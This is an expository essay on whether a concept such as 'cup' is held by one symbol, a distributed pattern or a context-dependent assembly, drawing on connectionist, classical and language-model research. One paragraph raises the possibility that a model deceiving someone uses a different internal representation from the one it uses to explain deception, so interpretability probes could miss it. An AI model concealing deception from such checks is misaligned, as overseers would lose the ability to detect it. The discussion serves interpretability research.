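# Does a Concept Such as "Cup" Have a Single Symbol? Local, Distributed and Context-Dependent Representation

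## The question: what in a mind or a network stands for a cup

A concept is what lets a person or a system recognise, think about and deal with things of one kind, such as cups. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have argued for decades about what a concept physically consists of. In a brain it must consist of nerve cells and their connections, and in an artificial neural network it must consist of numbers. But a single cell or number could stand for cups, or a large group acting together, or a different group on each occasion. Cups are a useful test case because people do such different things with them, including picking them up, describing them, saying what counts as a cup and occasionally catching a thrown one.

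### What each use of a cup needs

To pick up a cup, people have to open their hand to the right width before it arrives, and that width depends on what they mean to do next. Rounis, van Polanen and Davare (2018), in *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup*, asked twelve people to reach for a cup either to move it, gripping the rim, or to drink from it, gripping the handle. At their widest, thumb and finger were about 100 mm apart for the rim and about 55 mm apart for the handle. The handle had an effect even when people were told to ignore it. When reaching for the rim, they opened their hands to 102.8 mm if the cup had no handle and to 100.0 mm if it had one pointing towards them, although the two cups were equally wide. The difference was small but consistent across participants.

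Where people grasp a cup also varies. Scharoun, Scanlan and Bryden (2016), in *Hand and Grasp Selection in a Preferential Reaching Task*, let 39 right-handed students grasp a mug however they liked. The students grasped it by the handle in 53% of trials when they only had to pick it up, and in 26% when they had to pass it to someone. They used the handle 62% of the time when it faced them and 21% when it faced away. So grasping a cup requires combining its size and the position of its handle with a purpose.

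Describing a cup requires other information, such as its colour, material and shape, or the chip in its rim. Someone describing a cup over the telephone doesn't need its grip width in millimetres.

Defining a cup is different again, since it requires criteria for membership (what makes this a cup and that a glass or a bowl) but no particular cup. It is also surprisingly hard. In *On Cups*, Allan (2020) found that four scholarly definitions of the English noun cover only tea and coffee cups, while the Oxford English Dictionary also includes acorn-cups and bra-cups. Allan proposes that all kinds but one are hollow hemispheroids, but concedes that this explains "cup" by a rarer and more complex concept. The boundaries of the category are also vague. In *Cups and glasses*, Andersen set out to study when children learn this, on the hypothesis that they begin with a sharp boundary based on one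 or two visible features.

Catching needs a place and a time. *Tau and kappa in interception* (2022) puts the delay between sensing and moving at about 100 milliseconds, so a hand that simply went to where the cup appeared to be would get there late. Experiments on catching mostly use balls, but the geometry carries over. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, derived a formula for the flight time T of an object launched towards a catcher:

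T = 2sr / gθ

Here s is the object's real width, θ the angle it takes up in the eye, r the rate at which the line of sight to it rises at launch, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Width divided by angle gives distance, distance times the rate of rise gives upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by g gives the time in the air. A cup 8 cm wide and 4 metres away takes up 0.02 radians. If the line of sight to it rises at 1.25 radians a second, its upward speed is 5 metres a second and the catcher has about one second.

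The catcher cannot get s from the image in the eye and has to supply it, presumably from knowing how big such things are. The formula does not use colour or criteria of membership. Aguado and López-Moliner varied gravity and ball size by 10% in virtual reality, and the paths people took fitted a model built on this formula. However, *The earlier you know, the smoother you act* (2026) cites a large body of research for a rival account, in which catchers make no explicit prediction and keep adjusting to how the image moves. If that is right, catching may need almost nothing from the concept of a cup.

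These needs partly overlap. Size matters for grasping a cup and can matter for describing or catching one. There may therefore be a common core of the representation that stays the same across uses, or there may only be a family of overlapping representations. Listing what each use needs doesn't show which is true.

### The vocabulary

This section is about the concept of a cup, which differs from both the word "cup" and the referent, the china object on the table. One word can stand for several concepts. ConceptNet's *en cup (n)*, an entry in a public database of linked words and facts, connects the noun to a drinking vessel, a plant organ, a concave shape and an American liquid measure. Some linguists also separate a word's meaning from the concept. LibreTexts' *The nature of lexical meaning*, a textbook chapter, illustrates an approach in which the meaning of "chair" is part of a mental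 dictionary, while the concept of a chair belongs to general cognition.

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for one thing and keeps its identity wherever it is used. Stanford's BEHAVIOR project, which catalogues household tasks for simulated robots, uses the string "cup.n.01" as its symbol for cups. The entry for that string lists properties such as fillable, heatable and rigid, and tasks that involve a cup, such as cleaning cork mats, use the same string. The string works as a symbol because it is identical each time, even though it looks nothing like a cup.

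Neural networks consist of units rather than such strings. The units are nerve cells in a brain and artificial neurons in a computer model, and each has a level of activation that can be written as a number. Artificial networks usually have their units in layers, with connections from one layer to the next. The strength of a connection is called its weight. The activations of many units form a pattern, which can be written as an ordered list of numbers, or vector.

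Suppose a layer of four units responds to a cup with the pattern (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0), and a unit in the next layer has weights of 1, 0, 0.5 and −1 on its connections from those four. Its input is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1), or 1.25. Real layers have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a network that runs strictly forwards, the pattern in one layer fully determines everything after it. This is why researchers often study one layer at a time.

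Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, stress the distinction between a network's patterns of activity and its weights. A pattern is a temporary response to a given input, while the knowledge that produces the response lies in the weights, which persist. When nobody is seeing or thinking of a cup, there is no cup pattern anywhere, only connections that can produce one.

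An operator is a process, such as naming, comparing or planning a grip, that acts on representations. In an ordinary computer program, operators are code and representations are data, so they are easy to tell apart. In a network, both are made of units and weights, and the theorist has to decide where to draw the line between them.

Most of the debate relies on two terms that come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a local representation, one unit stands for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A representation is local or distributed only relative to the entities in question. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" to "moving", which also makes sense only relative to something else. Plaut and McClelland give the standard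 illustration, a 1981 model of reading in which one layer has a unit for each letter in each position. That layer is local for letters but distributed for words, since "time" activates four units, each of which also serves other words.

The entity a unit stands for may be an individual or a whole category. In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, Coltheart reserves "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds to one particular object, such as one's own grandmother, and uses "gnostic unit" for one that responds to all members of a category, such as cups. Both count as local representations.

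### Three questions that often pass for one

In arguments over concepts, the question of whether a representation is local or distributed tends to combine three questions: how many units represent the concept, whether the same units represent it in every use, and whether a single unit means anything by itself. Answering one leaves the other two open, as small examples show.

A concept can be spread over many units that each have an exact meaning. In the reading model, "time" takes four units, each with a meaning such as "t in first position". Many units can also share the same meaning. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* discusses a nerve cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and observes that finding the only such cell among billions would be extremely unlikely, so there must be more of them. A brain could likewise hold ten thousand interchangeable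 cup cells, each of which meant "cup" by itself. It is also possible for few units to be active at once even though each responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland distinguish the fraction of units that are active from how unrelated the things are that one unit responds to, and they cite the rodent hippocampus, a memory region where few cells fire at once. A cell there can mark one spot in one enclosure and an entirely different spot in a similar-looking enclosure.

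The number of units that represent a concept doesn't determine whether the same units serve every use. A brain could have one cell for cups to be grasped and another for cups to be named. Both representations would be local, but they would share no cells. A pattern over a thousand units, however, might be identical in all four uses. The 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues describes a case in between, in which a network stores facts like "chimpanzees like onions", where it matters who likes what. In one scheme, the network combines the pattern for an item with a pattern for its role in the sentence to produce a third pattern, which does not contain the item's own pattern as a part. The pattern for chimpanzees as the ones doing the liking therefore differs, unit by unit, from the pattern for chimpanzees alone, and the network needs extra machinery to get from one to the other. A role in a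 sentence isn't a use like gripping or catching, but the scheme shows that a distributed concept can still change its pattern with its surroundings.

Sameness also comes in degrees. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes an AI design in which some concepts keep much the same meaning each time the system uses them, others end up "messy", and most fall in between. Measurements of sameness can mislead. If a brain scan differs between gripping a cup and naming it, some of the difference comes from the operators, gripping and naming, rather than from the concept of a cup.

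The remaining question, what a single unit means, is easiest to see in a toy network. Suppose one unit is active for cups, bells and crabs, another for cups, ladders and the moon, and a third for cups, soup and Tuesdays. All three are active together only for a cup, so the network can identify cups, but an observer learns nothing useful from any one unit. Hinton and colleagues describe this way of encoding an item, as the intersection of the sets that its active units cover. Suppose instead that the sets are hollow things, things with handles and things people drink from. Their intersection still picks out cups, along with mugs, which a fourth unit would have to distinguish. There are still three units, and each still stands for the same set from one use to the next, but each now has a meaning that a person could write on a label. Hinton and colleagues recommend sets more like these, in which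 belonging to one implies something about belonging to others, because connections can then exploit the regularity.

### Four views

One view is that a cup has a single symbol or dedicated unit, which every use of the concept involves. A second is that the concept is one pattern over many units, each of which also helps to represent other things. A third view, context-dependent assembly, is that people and networks assemble the concept for each use from the units and operators that use requires, and that no fixed pattern is common to all uses. Researchers who study language models often work with a fourth view, that the concept is a direction, meaning a fixed set of multipliers, one for each unit in a layer. These multipliers turn any pattern into one number for how strongly "cup" is present, as the weights in the four-unit example turned a pattern into 1.25.

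These views are not always rivals. Hinton and colleagues offered distributed representations as a way of building symbolic schemes in parallel hardware, and warned against treating them as a replacement for such schemes. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, likewise want vectors to unify older theories. They want a single format to support similarity, features, definitions, relations and procedural knowledge, as well as concepts that people make up on the spot, like "items you'd take from your home in a fire". Where the views conflict, they differ mostly on whether anything stays fixed from one use of a concept to the next and whether a single unit is the right place to look for it.

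Anyone looking for a concept inside an AI system has to assume one of these views before starting. If concepts have their own units, the researcher can check the units one by one until the right one turns up. If they are patterns or directions, the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from the system's activations. If the system assembles them for each use, a probe trained on descriptions of cups might find nothing while the system plans how a robot hand should grip one, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that no cup was represented. Such a mistake would matter more with a concept like deception. Bau traces one influential line of this research, by Elhage, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, to the hope of listing every feature inside a model and so gaining confidence that it will never deliberately deceive. With one neuron per feature,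 a list of neurons would be enough. But if a model uses one representation to explain the word "deceive" and another when deceiving someone, a researcher could find the one used for explaining and miss the one used for deceiving.

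## The case for one symbol or one unit per concept

The view that every use of the concept "cup" involves the same symbol or unit comes in two versions, whose defenders often disagree. In the classical version, thinking resembles a computer program working on symbols, and the same symbol for cups appears in every thought about cups. This is a claim about how thoughts are built, and it could be true of many kinds of hardware. The localist version is about the hardware itself. It holds that the mind is a network in which one unit, or a few interchangeable ones, stands for cups.

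### The classical version: one symbol in many thoughts

The best-known argument for the classical version comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They were attacking connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of thought systematicity.
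2. It needs an explanation. If each thought were a single item without parts, someone could have one of these thoughts and lack the other, just as a tourist can memorise one sentence from a phrase book and be unable to say anything else.
3. The two thoughts would go together if they consisted of the same parts in a different arrangement.
4. The parts must also mean roughly the same in both arrangements. Otherwise the thoughts would share parts without being related in meaning.
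5. So thoughts consist of symbols that recur from one thought to another with roughly the same meaning.

By this reasoning, someone who can think that the cup is on the saucer can also think that the saucer is on the cup, because both thoughts contain the same symbol for cups.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also appeal to productivity, the ability in principle to think indefinitely many thoughts with a finite brain, which seems to require reusable parts. But people only ever think finitely many thoughts, and leading connectionists rejected the idealisation to an unlimited number. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rely more on systematicity, which doesn't depend on that idealisation. They are even prepared to bet that animals are systematic, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle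 is larger.

Symbols with parts would also explain how people handle new cases. Suppose a machine writes down P whenever it finds "P and Q" on its tape. It can infer "the cup is full" from "the cup is full and the saucer is chipped", even if it has never processed either statement before, because the rule depends only on the form of the statement. In a simple network with one unit for "A and B" and another for "A", the inference is a connection between the two units, and each new pair of statements needs its own connection.

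Fodor and Pylyshyn say that, for their purposes, whether a concept takes one unit or many "will usually be of little consequence", because spreading a symbol over a thousand neurons doesn't give it parts that mean anything. Spreading it over meaningful features doesn't give it parts like those of a sentence either. Having a handle may be part of what defines a cup, but the symbol for having a handle isn't part of the symbol for cups in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". A set of features also doesn't show who does what. If the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally is the set {John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient}, then the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary is the same set. Special features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would distinguish the two beliefs, but a mind would then need about as many basic features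 as there are sentences.

The fourth step matters most for cups and is also the easiest to dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that idioms are exceptions, since knowing what a bucket is doesn't help you understand "kicked the bucket". They suspect that most other apparent shifts in meaning have different causes. For example, "chicken" in "feed the chicken" and "chicken to eat" is ambiguous between an animal and a food. The connectionist Paul Smolensky denied that meanings stay constant, using the example of coffee in different containers.

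The five steps concern thoughts. Even if all of them are sound, they support a common symbol for describing and defining cups, but they don't show that grasping a cup involves the same symbol.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. As he reads it, they first show that a network with one unit per concept cannot build complex thoughts out of simpler ones, and then claim that using many units per concept makes no difference. Every network does one or the other, so the argument implies that no network can build complex thoughts. But everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a Turing machine can work with structured symbols, so the argument must contain a mistake. Chalmers compares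 making an exception for such networks to defending a proof that life cannot arise on any planet by saying that it doesn't apply to the Earth.

This objection is too hasty, because Fodor and Pylyshyn define a connectionist theory as one in which the only basic relation among meaningful items is that some cause others to become active. In a network that implements a Turing machine, some meaningful items are also parts of others, so the network isn't connectionist in their sense and their argument doesn't apply to it. Chalmers considers a similar reading and rejects it because it just assumes that only symbols with literal parts can support this kind of thought. He is right that Fodor and Pylyshyn give little support for this assumption, beyond remarking that there don't seem to be any other explanations. But this shows that a premise is poorly supported, not that the argument's structure is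 flawed, and the way to challenge the premise is to produce another explanation.

In a small experiment, Chalmers showed that a network can transform a compressed sentence without first unpacking it into words. He used sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John", with five possible words each for the person acting, the verb and the person acted on, for a total of 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. One network compressed each sentence into a pattern over 13 units, in which the words no longer occupied separate places. He trained another network to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive counterpart. After training on 75 pairs, this network transformed all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

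So a process can respond to the structure of a sentence without finding the same symbol inside it each time. However, the experiment was tiny, and training covered 60% of the possible sentences, which Chalmers admits is more than people need. Each word also had its own fixed code when it entered the compressing network, so symbols did recur at the input, though not in the compressed representations.

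Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin had also objected that a network like this can be systematic but need not be, whereas a theory should explain why minds always are. Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that the task is to explain why development reliably produces the right wiring. He concedes that connectionists had no such explanation. Recurring symbols therefore remain a good explanation of systematicity, but not the only possible one.

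### The localist version: one unit for each word

If a network represents "John loves the girl" by activating its units for John, loving and the girl, then it represents "the girl loves John" by activating exactly the same units. Chalmers agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn on this point. Localists therefore usually argue that single units explain how people recognise things and that brains have the capacity for them, rather than arguing from the structure of thought.

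Their standard example is the 1981 reading model that has a unit for each letter in each position. James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who built it, called it the interactive activation model. Below the letter units it has units for the strokes that make up letters, and above them it has one unit for each word. Suppose someone sees the word TIME with the bottom of the last letter covered, so that it could be an E or an F:

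1. The active stroke units excite the letters that contain those strokes and inhibit the letters that don't. In the fourth position, both E and F become active.
2. The letter units excite the words that contain them. Of the first three letters, TIME gets support from all three, TIDE from two and TRIP from one.
3. The word units inhibit one another, so TIME, which has the most support, pushes the others down.
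4. TIME also sends activation back to its own letters, including the E.
5. The E unit is now more active than the F unit and suppresses it.

Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, reports that the model fitted a wide range of experiments. For example, it explains why people identify the letter A more reliably in the word FAST than alone, which had seemed paradoxical because a word contains more to read. In the model, an isolated A gets no help from any word unit.

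People also read letters more reliably in pronounceable non-words. The model does the same, even though it has no units for non-words. A string like MAVE partly activates the units for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE, which together support its letters. Some connectionists concluded that the word layer contains a distributed representation of the non-word. Feldman disagrees, because nothing in the layer represents the string's length or pronunciation, and the model could not recognise the string if it appeared again. One unit per word is thus enough for some generalisation to new cases, but it does not give the network a concept of them.

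### Whether a brain could afford one unit per concept

Feldman asked how a brain could store and use the contents of an encyclopedia. He began with the fact that people react in a few hundred milliseconds, only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. A conventional computer program, which fetches and interprets one instruction after another, would be far too slow if it ran on neurons. This is a problem for the view that the mind literally works like an ordinary computer, but Fodor and Pylyshyn aren't committed to that view, because they leave open whether many operations can happen at once.

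One of Feldman's arguments against widely spread patterns is that they require too many connections. If a concept is a pattern over N units and has to connect with M other concepts, the brain needs about N × M connections. If the N units instead feed a single unit that stands for the concept, and that unit connects to the other concepts, the brain needs N + M. With a pattern of 1,000 units and 50 other concepts, that is 1,050 connections instead of 50,000. Long-distance connections in the brain are much scarcer than local ones, so the reduction would matter most between distant regions, such as those for vision and speech.

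Giving each concept a few duplicate neurons solves the best-known problem with dedicated units, which is that a person whose only cup neuron died would lose the concept of a cup. Feldman estimates that about 100,000 neurons out of 100 billion die each day. At that rate, about 2.5% die in 70 years. If a concept had five duplicate neurons in different places, and they died independently, the chance of losing all five in that time would be about one in 100 million.

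The number of things to represent is a more serious difficulty. Feldman lists six properties that people see at each point of an image: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. If each has 10 distinguishable values, there are a million combinations. Vision has to cover about a million points, so having one neuron for each combination at each point would take a trillion neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

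His solution is to let each neuron respond precisely to one property and coarsely to the rest. For K properties with N values each, and neurons that lump together D values of every property but one, the number needed at each point is

K × N × (N/D)^(K−1)

With K = 6, N = 10 and D = 5, this comes to 6 × 10 × 2⁵, or 1,920 neurons instead of a million. But it now takes several neurons together to specify the combination. Feldman therefore rejects both the pure one-neuron view and its opposite, in which every neuron helps to represent everything. He concludes that a concept takes between 3 and 100 units. That is still close to the localist view, because different concepts mostly use different units.

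### The superposition catastrophe

Shared units have a cost when two things are present at once. Take four units, which stand for large, small, upright and lying on its side, in that order. A large upright cup is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a small cup on its side is (0, 1, 0, 1). If both are on the table, the network adds the patterns. The trouble is that a different pair of cups, a large one on its side and a small upright one, gives the same total:

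(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

Someone who had only the total would know that there was a large cup but not which way up it was. This problem is called the superposition catastrophe, where superposition means adding patterns together. Feldman describes a case with the same structure, involving size and orientation, and calls the false combinations "ghosts".

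Dedicated units remove the ambiguity. Suppose the four units stand instead for a large upright cup, a large cup on its side, a small upright cup and a small cup on its side. The two scenes are then (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are easy to tell apart. This is probably the best reason for local units, because the brain constantly deals with several things at once.

However, the remedy only works for combinations that have their own unit, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, as it did with the six visual properties. The same catastrophe occurs with "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", even in a network that has a unit for each word. Localists can add a unit for each whole thought, which is hopeless, or a way of marking roles, which takes them towards Fodor and Pylyshyn's structured symbols.

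Patterns over many units can also avoid most collisions if only a few units are active in each pattern. Feldman cites David Willshaw's calculation that the number of active units should grow only with the logarithm of the memory's size, which gives about 20 active units per concept in a memory of a million units. The catastrophe is therefore a much weaker argument against sparse patterns than against heavily overlapping ones.

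### Page's manifesto and the problem of new cases

By the late 1990s, most connectionist models in psychology used distributed representations. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, Page (2000) argued that psychologists had underestimated localist models, which he said must contain local representations but can also contain distributed ones. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) stands by the manifesto and restates his disputed definition, under which a localist model must have, for every familiar item of the kind it is about, at least one unit that responds most strongly to that item.

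A concept's unit may also respond to things other than that concept. Page imagines a cell for his great-aunt, which would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Localist models use this graded response to handle new cases. A cup of an unfamiliar design activates the units for familiar cups according to how much it resembles them, and the network can use what it has learned about those cups.

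*The case against distributed representations* (2000), a short commentary on the manifesto, argues that distributed representations are involved whenever localist models generalise. In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, Plaut and McClelland (2000) explain that which units a new item activates depends entirely on the features it shares with familiar items, and that those features are a distributed pattern that feeds the local units. They also object that Page's proposal doesn't explain how a network could discover useful features. These criticisms seem right, but they don't refute Page, who never claimed that localist models do without distributed inputs. They do imply that much of what someone knows about cups would lie in the features and connections below the cup unit.

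Plaut and McClelland also ask when a network should create a new unit. A reader who sees the misspelling "Antartica" could assign it to the existing unit for "Antarctica" or give it a new one. Someone who visits a Wendy's with the salad bar in an unusual place might or might not need a unit for that kind of Wendy's. The same question arises for a handleless cup that could pass for a bowl. The modeller must decide how much mismatch to tolerate, and in Plaut and McClelland's experience, getting satisfactory results takes careful tuning, often to the particular training examples. They think learning should settle these questions instead. They expect it to produce nearly local codes where similar inputs need unrelated responses, as when people put names to faces. Where similar inputs need similar responses, as when people read English words aloud, they expect overlapping patterns.

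### Roy's stronger claim

Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, goes further than Page and holds that the brain uses local representation widely, starting at the earliest stages of perception. He calls a unit local if it has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to the activity of other units. In *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), he adds that cells for complex things such as faces and objects are also widespread. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (2017) adds evidence from cells that respond to whole categories and from cortical columns, which are groups of neurons that neuroscientists regard as basic working units of the cortex. He also relies on recordings from single neurons in people.

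Roy's claim is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because his criterion counts a cell as local if it has a meaning by itself. A cell that responds to edges at a certain angle meets that criterion, but a brain full of such cells could still represent a cup as a pattern over thousands of them. Evidence from early vision therefore does little to show that anyone has a cup cell. Evidence from category cells is more relevant, but a researcher's ability to label a cell doesn't prove that the rest of the brain treats the cell's activity as standing for the category. Not all of Roy's allies think such cells work alone. Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues (2018) report in *Representation in the Brain* that Feldman and John Tsotsos argue that a network of cells for subordinate concepts may support each cell that stands for a whole concept.

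### Language models with local representations

*Localist LLMs* (2025) applies localism to language models, the AI systems that generate text. It proposes a mathematical way to adjust how local or distributed a model's representations are, to make the model easier to inspect without losing too much performance.

The experiments on this idea measure whether a language model's attention is "local", meaning concentrated on few positions in the text, rather than whether a unit stands for a concept. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on each of the others. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, divided the text into blocks of five consecutive tokens and penalised models during training for spreading their attention across blocks.

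Diederich's models were small, with two layers and 23 million parameters. Without the penalty, attention had an entropy of 7.18 bits, equivalent to spreading it evenly over about 145 positions. At the most local setting, entropy fell to 5.36 bits, or about 41 positions, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 4.66 to 8.51. An intermediate setting predicted as well as the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 4.65, but its entropy was 7.14 bits, so it was hardly more local. Diederich says users can turn the dial without retraining, but he trained a separate model at each setting to get the perplexity figures.

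A follow-up, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025), reports similar results. Diederich adapted GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), this time placing the boundaries between blocks where the meaning of the text shifted. With an equally strong penalty in all layers, perplexity was 22.4% worse than without one. When he concentrated the penalty in the last layers, perplexity was only 4.0% worse, but most of the locality was lost. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely attention kept to the blocks, this version scored 0.194, compared with 0.119 for the ordinary model and 0.509 for the one with equal penalties.

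In *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025), Diederich also derives a penalty strength above which attention should stay within the right block. The derivation assumes, among other things, that representative tokens in the right block already match better than those in any other block by a fixed margin, which is much of what needs to be shown. The blocks are again sets of positions in the text, and none of these results is evidence about whether a language model could work with one unit per concept.

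## The case for one pattern over many units

Hinton and colleagues admit at the start of their 1986 chapter that giving each concept its own unit would be simpler than having concepts share units. Their main argument for distributed representations is that they make better use of a network's hardware. Another advantage is that what the network learns about one thing automatically affects how it treats similar things.

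They expect different modules to handle things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with the shared patterns inside each module. They don't claim that a concept is spread over the whole brain, so their view fits the evidence that different parts of the brain do different jobs.

### How many concepts fit into a set of units

With n units that are either on or off, a local scheme can distinguish n concepts. If any combination of active units can stand for a concept, the number is 2ⁿ, as Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, point out. If exactly k units are active at a time, it is n! / (k!(n − k)!). For 100 units, this gives:

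| Scheme | Distinguishable patterns |
|---|---|
| One unit per concept | 100 |
| Exactly 5 units active | about 75 million |
| Any combination | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A practical network would not use every combination, because a single misfiring unit would then turn any concept into another one. A pattern is also useless unless the connections can give it the right effects, and this requirement limits the number of concepts far more than the number of possible combinations does.

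Shared units also make it easier to add concepts. In a local scheme, a new concept needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that a given unit connects to six particular others is (1/100)⁶, or one in a trillion, so the chance that any of the million does is about one in a million. Feldman and others proposed routes through intermediate units, but each route uses several units to replace one connection. A distributed network can instead make small changes to many weights until a new pattern becomes stable. One pattern can also gradually split into two, so handleless cups can become a separate concept without a one-time decision about whether to give them a unit.

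### Coarse coding

Units that each respond to a broad range of positions can together represent a position more precisely than units that each respond to a narrow range. Suppose 100 units represent where a cup stands on a table one metre square. If each unit covers its own square patch, the patches are 10 cm wide, and a cup sliding straight across the table passes through ten of them. Suppose instead that each unit responds whenever the cup is within 20 cm of its own centre point, and that these points are scattered at random over the table. About 40 of them lie within 20 cm of the cup's path. Ignoring the edges of the table, each of these 40 units switches on once and off once, so the pattern changes about 80 times. Each unit is less informative about where the cup is, but together the units distinguish about eight times as many positions along the path.

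Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. For a space with d dimensions, they give its accuracy a as

a ∝ n × r^(d−1)

where n is the number of units and r the radius of each unit's zone. Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy in two dimensions and multiplies it by 2⁵, or 32, in six. With one unit per patch, accuracy grows only with the dth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling it takes 64 times as many units, whereas coarse coding takes twice as many.

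However, coarse coding stops working when several things are close together, since one zone may then contain two cups. Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the usual distance between things that are present at the same time. Neighbouring positions also activate mostly the same units, so they have similar effects on the rest of the network. That is fine for reaching, where a cup 1 cm further left needs nearly the same movement, and for concepts as long as similar things mostly need similar treatment.

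### How a fact about cups spreads to mugs

Take eight units that stand for features of crockery:

| | Hollow | Handle | For drinking | Saucer | Thick walls | Wide | For eating | Stackable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each item has four active units, so the similarity between two items is the number of active units they share divided by four. This similarity is 0.75 for cup and mug, and 0.25 for cup and bowl.

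We can now add an output unit for "fits under the coffee machine", with all its weights at zero, and teach the network that cups fit. The output for cups should be 1 but is 0, so the learning rule divides the difference equally among the four active units and raises the weight from each by 0.25. The output for cups is now 1. The outputs for mugs and bowls have also risen, to 0.75 and 0.25, although we taught the network nothing about whether they fit.

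Suppose mugs turn out to be too tall. To bring their output to 0, the rule lowers the weights of the mug's four active units by 0.1875 each. Cups share three of those units, so their output falls to 0.44. If the teacher keeps alternating between the two facts, the weights settle at 1/7 for each of the three shared features, 4/7 for the saucer and −3/7 for thick walls. Cups then give 1 and mugs give 0, because the network now relies on the features that distinguish them.

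In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably expect gorillas to like them too, but will expect it less after hearing that gibbons and orangutans don't. For a network to do this, part of the pattern must be the same for all apes and another part must distinguish one kind of ape from another.

Recall works in a similar way. A partial description activates some of the units, and these activate the others that usually go with them. In such a network, remembering that a cup had a saucer is the same kind of process as assuming that it had one. Hinton and colleagues count this in favour of their theory because people's memories also mix recall with plausible reconstruction.

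### A network that learned twenty words

Sometimes similar things need unrelated responses. "Cup" and "cut" share two letters, but their meanings have little in common. Using one unit per word looks most attractive in such cases, so Hinton and colleagues tried to show that shared units could handle them too.

They begin with a calculation. Suppose each word activates u units in a middle layer, and each of these units responds to w different words and excites every feature that belongs to the meaning of any of them. A feature becomes active only if all u units excite it. If a proportion p of words have a given feature, the chance that it becomes active by mistake is

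(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10, the chance of a feature becoming active by mistake is about 13 in a million. A thousand middle units would be enough for 4,000 words. But if a fifth of all words had the feature (p = 0.2), it would almost always become active by mistake, so the scheme only works if most features of meaning are rare.

Their network had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning. It learned 20 three-letter words with random meanings, where each feature had a 20% chance of belonging to a given word. After long training, it produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time. This doesn't show that sharing units between words saves units, since 20 middle units could also have represented the 20 words with one unit each. Damaging the network produced more interesting results.

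Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words, and didn't eliminate any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Connections among the meaning units cause these errors by pulling a slightly wrong pattern towards a familiar one. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make errors that look similar, such as reading PEACH as "apricot". In the network, the letters can lead to roughly the right meaning and then to the wrong word. Such errors would be strange if reading meant looking up an entry in a mental dictionary, because someone who had found the entry for "peach" should be able to say it.

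Hinton and colleagues also added noise to every connection of the middle units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had from the same accuracy during its original training. It even improved on words left out of the retraining, although the meanings were random and the other words gave no clue to them. They argue that every weight helps to store many words, so retraining on some words removes noise from weights that also store the others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way.

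In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp report a similar effect in people, who recover some partly forgotten associations when they relearn others. This seems to happen, for example, with the words of a forgotten language. Stone and Jupp prove that in neural network models the effect follows from storing associations in distributed form.

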